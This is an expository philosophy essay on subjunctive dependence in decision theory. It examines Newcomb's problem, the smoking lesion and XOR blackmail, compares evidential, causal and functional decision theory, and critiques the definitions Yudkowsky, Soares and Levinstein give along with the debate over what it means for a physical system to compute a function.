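# Subjunctive dependence: how to define a dependence between facts that need not be causal

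## The decision problems and the causal notion of dependence

One fact subjunctively depends on another if it would differ were the other different, whether or not a cause connects them. The term belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, though no signal passes between the machines and their designs may differ. On their view, a good prediction of a choice depends on the choice in the same way, and an agent should take that into account when she decides. They build functional decision theory (FDT) on this idea. They concede that nobody yet has a general method for finding which facts subjunctively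 depend on which, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

FDT has two older rivals. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it indicates, and one following causal decision theory (CDT) judges it by its effects. Three decision problems that also predate FDT show where the theories differ.

### Newcomb's problem, the twins and the smoking lesion

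Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing.

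| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet nearly all one-boxers get $1,000,000, while nearly all two-boxers get $1,000.

The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Two people who know they reason alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

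Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. Defecting corresponds to taking the visible thousand, and the partner's cooperation supplies the million. He held that what matters in both problems is that nothing the agent does affects whether she gets her million. The timing of the prediction doesn't matter, and nobody even has to make one, as long as there is some process whose result could support a prediction. The best such process is a replica of the agent facing a replica of her predicament, and the replica might be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits or a set of marks on paper. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, records the objection that Lewis neglected differences in what the agents in the two problems know. The two problems still share their payoffs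 and the causal independence of the million from the agent's choice.

Brian Skyrms described the smoking lesion, a decision problem without a predictor, in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

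### What an act indicates

One way to ask what depends on an act is to ask how probable various things are given that the agent performs it. This is ordinary conditional probability, and EDT uses nothing else. Write V for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation. Leaving aside anything the agent observes beforehand, EDT prescribes the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | Act = *a*).

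In Newcomb's problem the agent who supposes that she one-boxes should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full, and the agent who supposes that she two-boxes should be 1% confident:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing. (In their passage on EDT Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure as $999,000. This is a slip, and their later calculation for FDT has the right number.)

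But by the same calculation, an agent in the smoking lesion problem should not smoke. The lesion takes the place of a disposition to two-box, cancer takes the place of a prediction of two-boxing, and smoking takes the place of taking both boxes. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, refraining has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000. Most writers on the subject find this absurd, because giving up cigarettes in that world doesn't protect anyone from cancer.

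The lesion case has a known weakness as an argument against EDT. Ellery Eells pointed out that it works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires. If she notices her craving, she already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and add that in a population that followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. They prefer a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, the house has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. An agent who follows EDT therefore pays, even if she knows herself perfectly and although paying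 has no effect on the termites. The difficulty for conditional probability thus doesn't depend on the lesion case, which remains useful as the simplest example of it.

### What would have been different

Conditional probability also gives wrong answers in simpler cases. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have ended up with $99 less. This last claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something else were true.

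Lewis used counterfactuals to define causal dependence. An event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* when *e* would occur if *c* did and would not occur if *c* did not. For example, a window's breaking depends on Suzy's throwing her rock if it would not have broken otherwise, but not on Billy's tying his shoes if it would have broken anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that the truth of such conditionals depends on similarity between possible worlds. Roughly, a conditional is true if its "then" part is true in the worlds most like the actual one in which its "if" part is true.

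Robert Stalnaker brought this into decision theory in a letter to Lewis of 1972. He proposed to weigh each outcome by the probability of a conditional. With *A* > *S* short for "if the agent did *A*, *S* would obtain", and U for utility, the expected utility of an act is

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*A* > *S*) × U(*A* & *S*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *S*. The predictor has already acted, so on Stalnaker's reading "if she one-boxed, the box would be full" and "if she two-boxed, the box would be full" have the same probability, namely the probability that the box is full. Two-boxing then wins by $1,000. Lewis later reached the same verdict without probabilities of conditionals. He divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does, and averaged over them with weights that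 do not vary with the act.

This reasoning depends on holding the prediction fixed while varying the choice, but the word "would" does not require that. In English, one can also say that if she had two-boxed, the predictor would have predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the general problem of which facts to hold fixed to Nelson Goodman. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. It cannot assume every actual fact, since one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still hold if the match were struck, but that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular. Context helps determine which facts to keep. We might say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb when we are discussing his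 ruthlessness, or catapults when we are discussing his weapons.

Determinism makes the choice even harder. If the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together determine what an agent does, then for her to do something else, the laws would have to be broken or the initial state would have to be different. The philosopher Schwarz notes on his blog that giving up either the laws or the initial state is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT. He doubts that a recent attempt to keep both succeeds.

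### Setting a variable by hand

Structural models give an explicit rule about what to keep. In the version that Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, applies to these problems, each variable gets an equation that specifies how its direct causes, plus a random term for everything left out, determine its value. For the smoking lesion the equations run as follows, with the random terms omitted after the first line:

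- Lesion := f(random factors)
- Smoking := g(Lesion)
- Cancer := h(Lesion)
- Utility := k(Smoking, Cancer)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, and never the reverse. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it. To intervene on Smoking, one deletes its equation, writes in the chosen value wherever Smoking appears, and recomputes the variables downstream. Lesion and Cancer are not downstream of Smoking, so they keep their values. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in a suitable way, so it need not be a human action.

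*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference between intervening and observing with a fire alarm. An office has a fire with probability 0.005. The alarm goes off 98% of the time when there is a fire and 15% of the time when there isn't. Someone who learns that the alarm is ringing should raise her probability of fire to 0.032. Someone who supposes that a malfunction set it off removes the arrow from fire to alarm in the causal graph, so her probability of fire stays at 0.005. The probability that people evacuate the building rises to 0.98 in both cases, because evacuation is an effect of the alarm.

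The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the operation as do(Act = *a*), and with it CDT becomes the instruction to pick the act with the highest value of

E(V | do(Act = *a*)).

In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the disposition, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The same reasoning applies to the other two problems.

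| Problem | Expected value given the act | Result of intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box $990,000; two-box $11,000 | two-boxing better by $1,000 |
| Twin dilemma (perfect twins) | cooperate $1,000,000; defect $1,000 | defecting better by $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | refrain $990,000; smoke $11,000 | smoking better by $1,000 |

### Is there a relation that separates the predictor from the lesion?

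Neither method separates the first row of the table from the last, because conditioning links the act to both the prediction and the lesion, while intervening on the act links it to neither. Someone who wants to one-box and to smoke needs a relation that holds between the choice and the prediction but not between the choice and the lesion. FDT is an attempt to supply one by intervening on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on the physical act. This function takes the agent's information and goals and returns an act.

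Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems differ. A follower of CDT will sign a binding contract to one-box if it takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The same agent will refuse a contract not to smoke, since signing it would not improve her chances of survival. This is good evidence of a difference, but CDT can explain it on its own, because the early contract is a cause of the prediction but not of the cancer. The example does not show whether any such difference remains once the forecast is made and the agent faces the boxes.

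Causal decision theorists deny that any non-causal link should guide the choice at that point, because the million is already in the box or it is not, and nothing the agent can now do will change that. On their view, one-boxers give up a thousand dollars of actual wealth for a sign of wealth. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes this policy as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. A better predictor does not weaken the argument, and Lewis would defect against his twin however certain he was that they would decide alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and they can allow that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance while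 holding that the act itself is a mistake.

The claim that the one-boxer "would have done better" by taking both boxes changes her act but holds the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. They argue that each method of constructing hypothetical scenarios has its own notion of which act is better whatever happens, so an appeal to dominance cannot decide between the methods. That seems right, but it does not refute CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no signal travels back from the act to the prediction, and a causal theorist may fairly ask why anything other than causal influence should count. Leslie (1991) thought the answer was obvious. He argued that if a perfect double in another half of the universe is bound to throw a stone whenever I do, then by throwing one I "quasi-cause" his throw, which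 is as good as causing it if I want a stone thrown there. His argument assumes that the double would throw if I did, and a definition of subjunctive dependence has to specify what makes that true.

### Demands on a definition

The examples in the literature suggest four tests for a definition of subjunctive dependence. The first is that it should cover ordinary causation. A scribe who copies a calculator's display would write something else if the display were different, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

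A definition of subjunctive dependence should exclude coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match but do not depend on each other, since the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green. The smoking lesion problem is a stricter test because the correlation between smoking and cancer is not a coincidence, as a lesion causes both. The definition must still imply that whether someone gets cancer does not depend on their decision to smoke.

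A definition of subjunctive dependence should also specify what stays fixed, which is Goodman's problem again. Yudkowsky and Soares ask that an agent who imagines making a different choice imagine changes in all and only the things that depend on the output of her decision procedure. This standard is clear enough, but it presupposes the relation and so cannot define it. For causal dependence, the graph specifies what stays fixed, namely everything that is not downstream of the change. Subjunctive dependence needs some counterpart to the graph that covers suppositions about the output of a function, which, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, could not have been different.

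Finally, the definition should allow degrees of dependence. Real predictors make mistakes, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the link to an imperfect one as "weakened, but not eliminated". Even a very weak link can matter. Lewis worked out that conditioning favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005, which means the million need only be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Sjölander finds the same ratio in a causal setting, where EDT yields more money on average if making a whole population follow CDT instead would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001. Both results depend on the size of a difference in probability, evidential for Lewis and causal for Sjölander,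 so an agent could not apply either with a definition that returned only "dependent" or "independent".

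## The original definition: two systems computing the same function

### Forerunners

The idea that a choice can determine more than its physical effects is older than the name "subjunctive dependence". Yudkowsky and Soares credit several earlier writers with similar ideas, including the computer scientist Gary Drescher, the computer engineer Wei Dai, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and Yudkowsky himself.

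Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Newcomb's problem, published by Drescher in 2006, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who already sees the million gets no further evidence about it from her own choice, so she should take both boxes according to both EDT and CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should still leave the $1,000. If they are right, the million depends on her choice in a way that neither causal influence nor conditional probability captures.

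Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treated how programs run as depending on the output of an algorithm. He imagined an agent whose decision algorithm *S* receives a string *X* of memories and observations, and asked what follows if *S* returns *Y* instead of *Z*. Any program that calls *S* on *X* as a subroutine will receive *Y* and run accordingly. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences for programs that never call *S* but use another subroutine whose output is logically related to that of *S*. The other subroutine might be equivalent to *S*, agree with it only on some inputs, or return only the first bit of its output. Dai then viewed the physical universe as another program that contains *S*.

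Dai applied this to a coin toss. On heads, someone asks the agent for $100. On tails, a predictor gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on heads. In Dai's program, the heads branch calls *S* directly, while the tails branch calls a prediction routine that takes *S* as its argument. If the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong, paying leaves her with $5,050 on average and refusing leaves her with $100. But Dai left it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he did not specify, to determine how much the prediction routine's output depends on that of *S*.

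Yudkowsky was working on a similar theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) he advised an agent to choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, wherever else that computation runs. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a line from it that extends this control to "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". Which other computations this includes depends on the meaning of "dependent", which the line does not define.

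Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argued that a model of the world needs variables for such outputs. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor. She knows that the product is either 669186 or 669168 but has not worked out which, so for each screen she gives each number a probability of 50%. If her complete knowledge of the hardware made the two screens independent for her, she would give a probability of 25% to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25 to her. But she would not pay even ten cents for it, because she expects the screens to match. Yudkowsky therefore added a variable for the product, with an arrow to each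 screen. He proposed that an agent represent her own decision in the same way, with a variable for the output of her decision process and arrows from it to both her act and a simulation of her.

Spohn kept to causal dependence. In 2012 he used what *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) calls a "very non-standard version" of CDT to argue that causal decision theorists should one-box. FDT also allows dependence that isn't causal. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Soares and Levinstein 2017) presents FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

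### The definition and its examples

Yudkowsky and Soares begin from the intuition that a predictor depends in some respect on an agent's future action, while a lesion does not. Under their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. They do not say what it takes for a physical system to compute a function.

The two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 fit this definition. Logic guarantees that their displays agree unless one machine makes an error, for example because a cosmic ray strikes its circuitry. They compute the same function, but their methods and hardware may differ, and they need not share a history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe and suspecting that humans and aliens had independently discovered the axioms of arithmetic.

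The definition should mention inputs. A calculator adding 6288 and 1048 and another adding 2 and 2 compute the same function, addition, but display different results. Each display depends on the function's output for a given input. Yudkowsky had already distinguished an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has its inputs filled in and therefore only one output. The mention of two systems also seems unnecessary. If a calculator's display depends on the sum, it would still do so if every other calculator were destroyed.

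Newcomb's problem raises a more serious difficulty for this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the predictor does not literally implement the agent's decision function. They say she has an accurate representation of it, perhaps a mental model, a simulation or notes on scratch paper, so the agent "in effect" has a twin inside her mind. A simulation plausibly computes the agent's function, but notes on paper may not. The definition therefore covers Newcomb's problem, the case that motivated it, only if representing a function well enough counts as computing it. The researcher Stephen Casper later proposed a definition based on prediction instead.

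Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a scribe who copies what a display shows. They count the scribe's writing as subjunctively dependent on the display because it would differ if the display did, and for the same reason they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. They don't count a shared colour as subjunctive dependence when calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one in Paris.

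### Four relations under one name

The definition and the examples do not describe the same relation. Yudkowsky and Soares use "subjunctive dependence" and its variants for at least four.

| Relation | What depends on what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a function | a physical behaviour on a mathematical function | each display on the sum |
| Interdependence | two behaviours on each other | the agent's act and the predictor's model of her |
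| The "would have differed" test | one event on another | the scribe's writing on the display |
| An arrow in a model | one variable on another, according to a graph | the prediction on the output of the decision function |

These kinds of dependence differ in direction. A display depends on a sum, but nothing that happens to the display can change the sum. Levinstein and Soares rely on this when they deny that a brain lesion could alter what the FDT function returns. Interdependence runs both ways. Under the "would have differed" test, the scribe depends on the calculator but not the reverse, since a slip of her pen would not change the display. An arrow also has a direction, but only relative to a graph, which represents what some agent believes and may be mistaken.

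A small model shows how far apart these relations are. Suppose that calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, and that the scribe copies the Paris display. Each display takes its value from the sum, and her writing takes its value from the Paris display. Setting one variable by hand and recomputing whatever lies downstream gives these results:

| Change | Sum | Paris display | Tokyo display | Scribe's writing |
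|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7336 | 7336 | 7336 | 7336 |
| The scribe's pen slips | 7336 | 7336 | 7336 | 7000 |
| A cosmic ray alters the Paris display | 7336 | 7000 | 7336 | 7000 |
| The sum is 7000 | 7000 | 7000 | 7000 | 7000 |

If dependence means that changing one thing would change the other, the Tokyo display does not depend on the Paris display, as the cosmic ray example shows. Both displays depend on the sum. They change together only in the last row, where the supposition is impossible.

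In the pink calculators example, Yudkowsky and Soares change the Paris colour by a local act, the purchase of a different machine. If the scribe had bought a broken machine that showed 7000, the Tokyo display would still have read 7336. By the same test, the displays are therefore as independent of each other as the colours. However, varying the sum would change both displays, whereas nothing in the story would change both colours. If one factory had painted both calculators, a change in its paint would have changed both colours. The example therefore excludes coincidence but does not settle how to treat a shared cause.

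Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw, one arrow runs from the output of the decision function to the act and another runs from that output to the prediction. No arrow joins the act to the prediction, although the opening intuition was that the prediction depends on the act. Suppose the function returns one-boxing but a muscle spasm makes the agent grab both boxes. A predictor who had modelled her reasoning and not her muscles would still have filled the opaque box. FDT requires only that the prediction depend on the function's output, so the prediction need not depend on the movement of her hand.

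### Is causal dependence a special case?

The scribe copies the calculator's display without computing the sum. She would copy 7335 from a faulty display as readily as 7336, and she need not know what a plus sign means. If she computes any function, it is the one that returns its own input, which the calculator does not compute. She and the calculator therefore do not compute the same function, so the definition as stated does not make her writing depend on the calculator's output. In addition, the definition relates a behaviour to a mathematical object, while causal dependence relates one event to another. The definition as stated therefore does not support the claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

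One repair treats the scribe and the calculator as a single system that computes the sum, with her page as its output. Her writing would then depend on addition. But when the calculator is faulty, her writing follows the calculator's display and not the sum, and the display causes her writing. The repair would also make a window that breaks when a rock hits it part of a computing system with the person who threw the rock. Everything with a cause would then compute something, and sharing a function would no longer pick out a special class of cases.

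The reason that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the scribe makes a better definition. One fact depends on another if it would be different were the other different. This covers causal dependence in Lewis's counterfactual sense, and sharing a function becomes one of the things that can make such a conditional true. But Goodman's problem comes back, because the word "would" does not determine how the supposed change comes about. "If the Paris display had shown 7000" and "if the sum had been 7000" have different consequences in Tokyo.

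A graph can specify what to hold fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's graph to represent logical, mathematical and computational structure alongside causal structure. Causal arrows, such as the one from the display to the scribe's page, are then some of the graph's arrows, so causal dependence is a special case by construction. But they take the graph as given, and they doubt whether anyone can construct one satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. With such a graph, the "would have differed" reading repairs their claim. The original definition then serves as a reason to draw an arrow from a function's output to each system that computes it. Used this way, it is a substantive claim about when dependence holds, and it needs an argument, which a definition would not.

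### What the agent imagines changing

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference between FDT and CDT with Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The phrase "the cat and the dog" contains two tokens of one type, the word "the". A CDT agent supposes a change in a token, her own act here and now, while an FDT agent supposes a change in the type. In the twin dilemma, the type is the output of her decision function on this input, and her act and her twin's act are both tokens of it.

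The type cannot just be "defecting". A stranger who defects because a coin landed heads does the same kind of thing as the agent, but he would still have defected if her function had returned "cooperate". So the distinction helps only if we already know which events count as tokens of the same output, which a definition of subjunctive dependence was supposed to specify. Changing the type also doesn't mean choosing a different mind. Levinstein and Soares note that FDT still prescribes which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

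Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist and act on calculators, though talk of dependence on a function may seem to require both. They say they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could say instead that the decision-makers depend on each other. The two formulations are not quite equivalent, since a cosmic ray can alter one calculator's display without altering the other's. Defenders of the second formulation would have to exclude changes caused by an error in one system, and it is hard to define an error without mentioning the function that the system was supposed to compute.

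Yudkowsky had earlier avoided the commitment in a different way. His variable for 678 × 987 represents a reasoner's ignorance of the product, and he claimed only that this ignorance "exhibits causelike behavior" in her inferences, not that the number physically affects a screen. On this account, the dependence is relative to what somebody has not yet worked out, and he accepts that a reasoner who knew every logical implication of her beliefs would have no such ignorance to represent.

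Yudkowsky and Soares place an "all and only" condition on what an agent imagines changing. In Newcomb's problem, "all" prevents her from imagining that she takes both boxes while the prediction stays the same. In the smoking lesion problem, "only" prevents her from imagining that not smoking would rid her of the lesion.

XOR blackmail involves both halves of the condition. If the agent is going to pay on reading the letter, an infallible predictor sends it only when the house is sound. If she is going to refuse, the predictor sends it only when there are termites. The letter thus depends on what her function returns, and the termites do not. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The expected losses are:

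- paying: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000
- refusing: *t* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by (1 − *t*) × $1,000. (Levinstein and Soares also favor refusing, but by the full $1,000, because their formula charges the payer even when there are termites and no letter comes.) An agent following CDT also refuses, but she imagines that she would have received the letter even if she had paid, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. She violates the "all" half of the condition but still chooses correctly, so correct advice in a single problem is weak evidence that an agent has the right relation in mind.

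### Levinstein and Soares's version

*Cheating Death in Damascus* shifts the emphasis from the function to its copies. Levinstein and Soares describe subjunctive dependence as holding when several implementations of one function have identical results, even counterfactually, "for logical rather than causal reasons". They call the outputs of an agent and her twin "subjunctively interdependent" and say that instances of a function move in "subjunctive lock-step", meaning that if one copy were to return *a* on input *t*, the others would too. This condition includes the input that the earlier definition left out. It also makes the mutual relation between copies central, which makes the problem of cosmic rays central too. Levinstein and Soares could presumably reply that a machine struck by a cosmic ray has stopped implementing the function.

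The two versions of the paper differ slightly on what the agent controls. Soares and Levinstein wrote in 2017 that she controls the output of her algorithm and therefore the output of her twin's algorithm. In the later version, she controls her algorithm and therefore the algorithm her twin implements. The earlier wording is more accurate because under FDT she does not choose an algorithm.

Levinstein and Soares also use "function", "algorithm" and "program" interchangeably. Two programs that compute the same function give the same outputs, even if they use different methods. The twin in their example may not compute the same function as the agent, since she runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. An approximation could agree with the original on nearly every input and differ on the one that matters. They acknowledge that FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms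 and that nobody has a full one.

The case that gives the paper its title stretches the definition in another way. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he infallibly predicted whether she would stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he will go wherever he predicted she would be. Levinstein and Soares first suggest that Death runs a copy of her decision procedure. They then allow that he may just look her up in an appointment book, but hold that if the book is reliable, its entry depends on what her procedure returns. The book doesn't compute anything, so it raises the same problem as the scribe's notes.

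Levinstein and Soares add that a reliable predictor's decision depends on the agent's algorithm whatever means the predictor uses. Another of their examples counts against this. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that a predictor looks only at eye colour. She will be right about 99% of blue-eyed people, but her forecast for any one of them would be the same whatever that agent's function returned. Levinstein and Soares conclude, correctly, that there is no dependence here and that the agent should two-box. So a good record of forecasts is not enough for dependence; the forecast would also have to differ if the function returned something else. Whether the appointment book meets this condition depends on how its entries got there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the entries come from detailed observation of the past state of a deterministic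 world.

Levinstein and Soares's example that departs furthest from two systems computing the same function involves a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths, but she would rather live among them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. On the reading Levinstein and Soares prefer, being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. Whether she is one therefore depends on what her decision algorithm returns, and she should not press. No second system computes anything here, and her decision does not cause the condition she was born with. Her character depends on the algorithm's output because that output is part of what makes up her character. They also describe an alternative reading, on which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. On that reading,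 her decision makes no difference to whether she is a psychopath.

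## When a physical system counts as computing a function

### MacAskill's two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition works only if there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that there is no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it reverses the sign of every number it displays, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign machine adds and then returns the negative of the sum, so the two machines compute different functions. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both machines simply add. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and which function each computes depends on how we interpret its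 display.

The same goes for a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor has run the agent's algorithm and two-boxing if she hasn't, and which of these is true depends on how the simulation's symbols are read. MacAskill also has the opposite worry, that too many things compute the agent's function. Most accounts of computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states, and a system usually has many such mappings. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined making a different choice.

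One commenter replied that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic: their states correspond one to one. An agent's "two-box" corresponds in the same way to "deux boîtes" in a simulation that runs in French, and the decision problem determines which correspondence matters. This seems right as far as it goes. If a machine puts $1,000,000 in a box whenever the foreign calculator shows −4, we can work out when the box will be full without knowing what the minus sign means. MacAskill's example is therefore a stronger objection to the word "same" in "computing the same function" than to the idea that one thing depends on another.

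### A shared subfunction

Some defenders of FDT accept that the calculators compute different functions. They say that what a calculator computes cannot depend on how people read its display, since different people may read it differently. But the foreign machine must compute the sum before it can reverse the sign, so both machines depend on addition, which is a subfunction of what the foreign one computes. A machine that showed the sum plus one would depend on addition too.

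The obvious objection is that the ordinary calculator might instead work out −4 and then drop the sign. Each function is the other followed by a change of sign, so there is no mathematical reason to treat one as part of the other. One answer is that direction doesn't matter, because dependence only means that the two outputs are not independent across possible worlds, given the inputs. But if the inputs are 2 and 2, a working calculator shows 4 in every possible world, and a constant output cannot correlate with anything. If the inputs vary, the two outputs do correlate, but so do those of an adding machine and a multiplying machine given the same pairs of numbers.

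Subfunctions are also too easy to find. We could say that a multiplying machine adds its inputs *x* and *y* and then adds *xy* − *x* − *y*. Given 3 and 5, it would get 8, add 7 and show 15. Any numerical function can be related to addition in this way, and nobody would conclude that every calculation depends on addition. The subfunction reply works only if the machine passes through a state that holds the sum and uses that state to produce its answer. MacAskill's foreign calculator presumably does this, since it differs from ours only in the sign. But saying that a state "holds the sum" is already a claim about what the machine computes.

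### Why a rock does not compute everything

Philosophers of mind call this relation implementation and have long argued about it. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything implements almost any finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) reports that his theorem covers automata without input or output, and that any ordinary open system can implement them. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, uses the example of an automaton that runs through the states ABABABA. If we divide a minute into seven parts, a rock's exact physical condition is slightly different in each part. We can use "A" for any of its conditions in the odd-numbered parts and "B" for any of those in the even-numbered parts, and the rock has then gone through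 ABABABA. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

If this were enough, every rock would carry out the agent's decision procedure while she deliberated, and she would have to suppose that all of them would behave differently if she chose differently.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejected Putnam's argument and set out a stricter account of implementation. On this account, the system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the automaton's state, and the causal relations among those parts must match the automaton's rules, even for inputs the system never received. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of multiplication. A system does not multiply just because one of its runs maps onto 3 × 3 = 9. It must also be a system that would have given the right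 product for other inputs. The rock fails this test because the labels "A" and "B" describe only what it did, not what it would have done otherwise.

Chalmers's condition answers one version of MacAskill's worry about the economy, where a series of economic figures happens to match a single run of the agent's algorithm. It does not help if the economy would have matched the algorithm on every input. The researcher Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that a good account should avoid this result and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on what it computes. This gives other people a reason to want such an account too, though it doesn't show what the account would be.

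In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop objected to Chalmers's use of unrealised inputs. His argument needs only a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited time everything goes through the steps an automaton takes on one fixed input. Bishop's target was a theory of mind, where one may doubt that things that never happened can affect what somebody experiences. Dependence, however, is a matter of what would have been different, so a definition of it can hardly leave counterfactuals out, even though a decision is a single run on a single input.

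Chalmers's test concerns what a system would do if its input were different, whereas an FDT agent keeps the input fixed and supposes that the output is different. A calculator that passes the test computes addition, but we still can't infer from the test what the calculator would show if 2 + 2 were 5.

### One circuit, two functions

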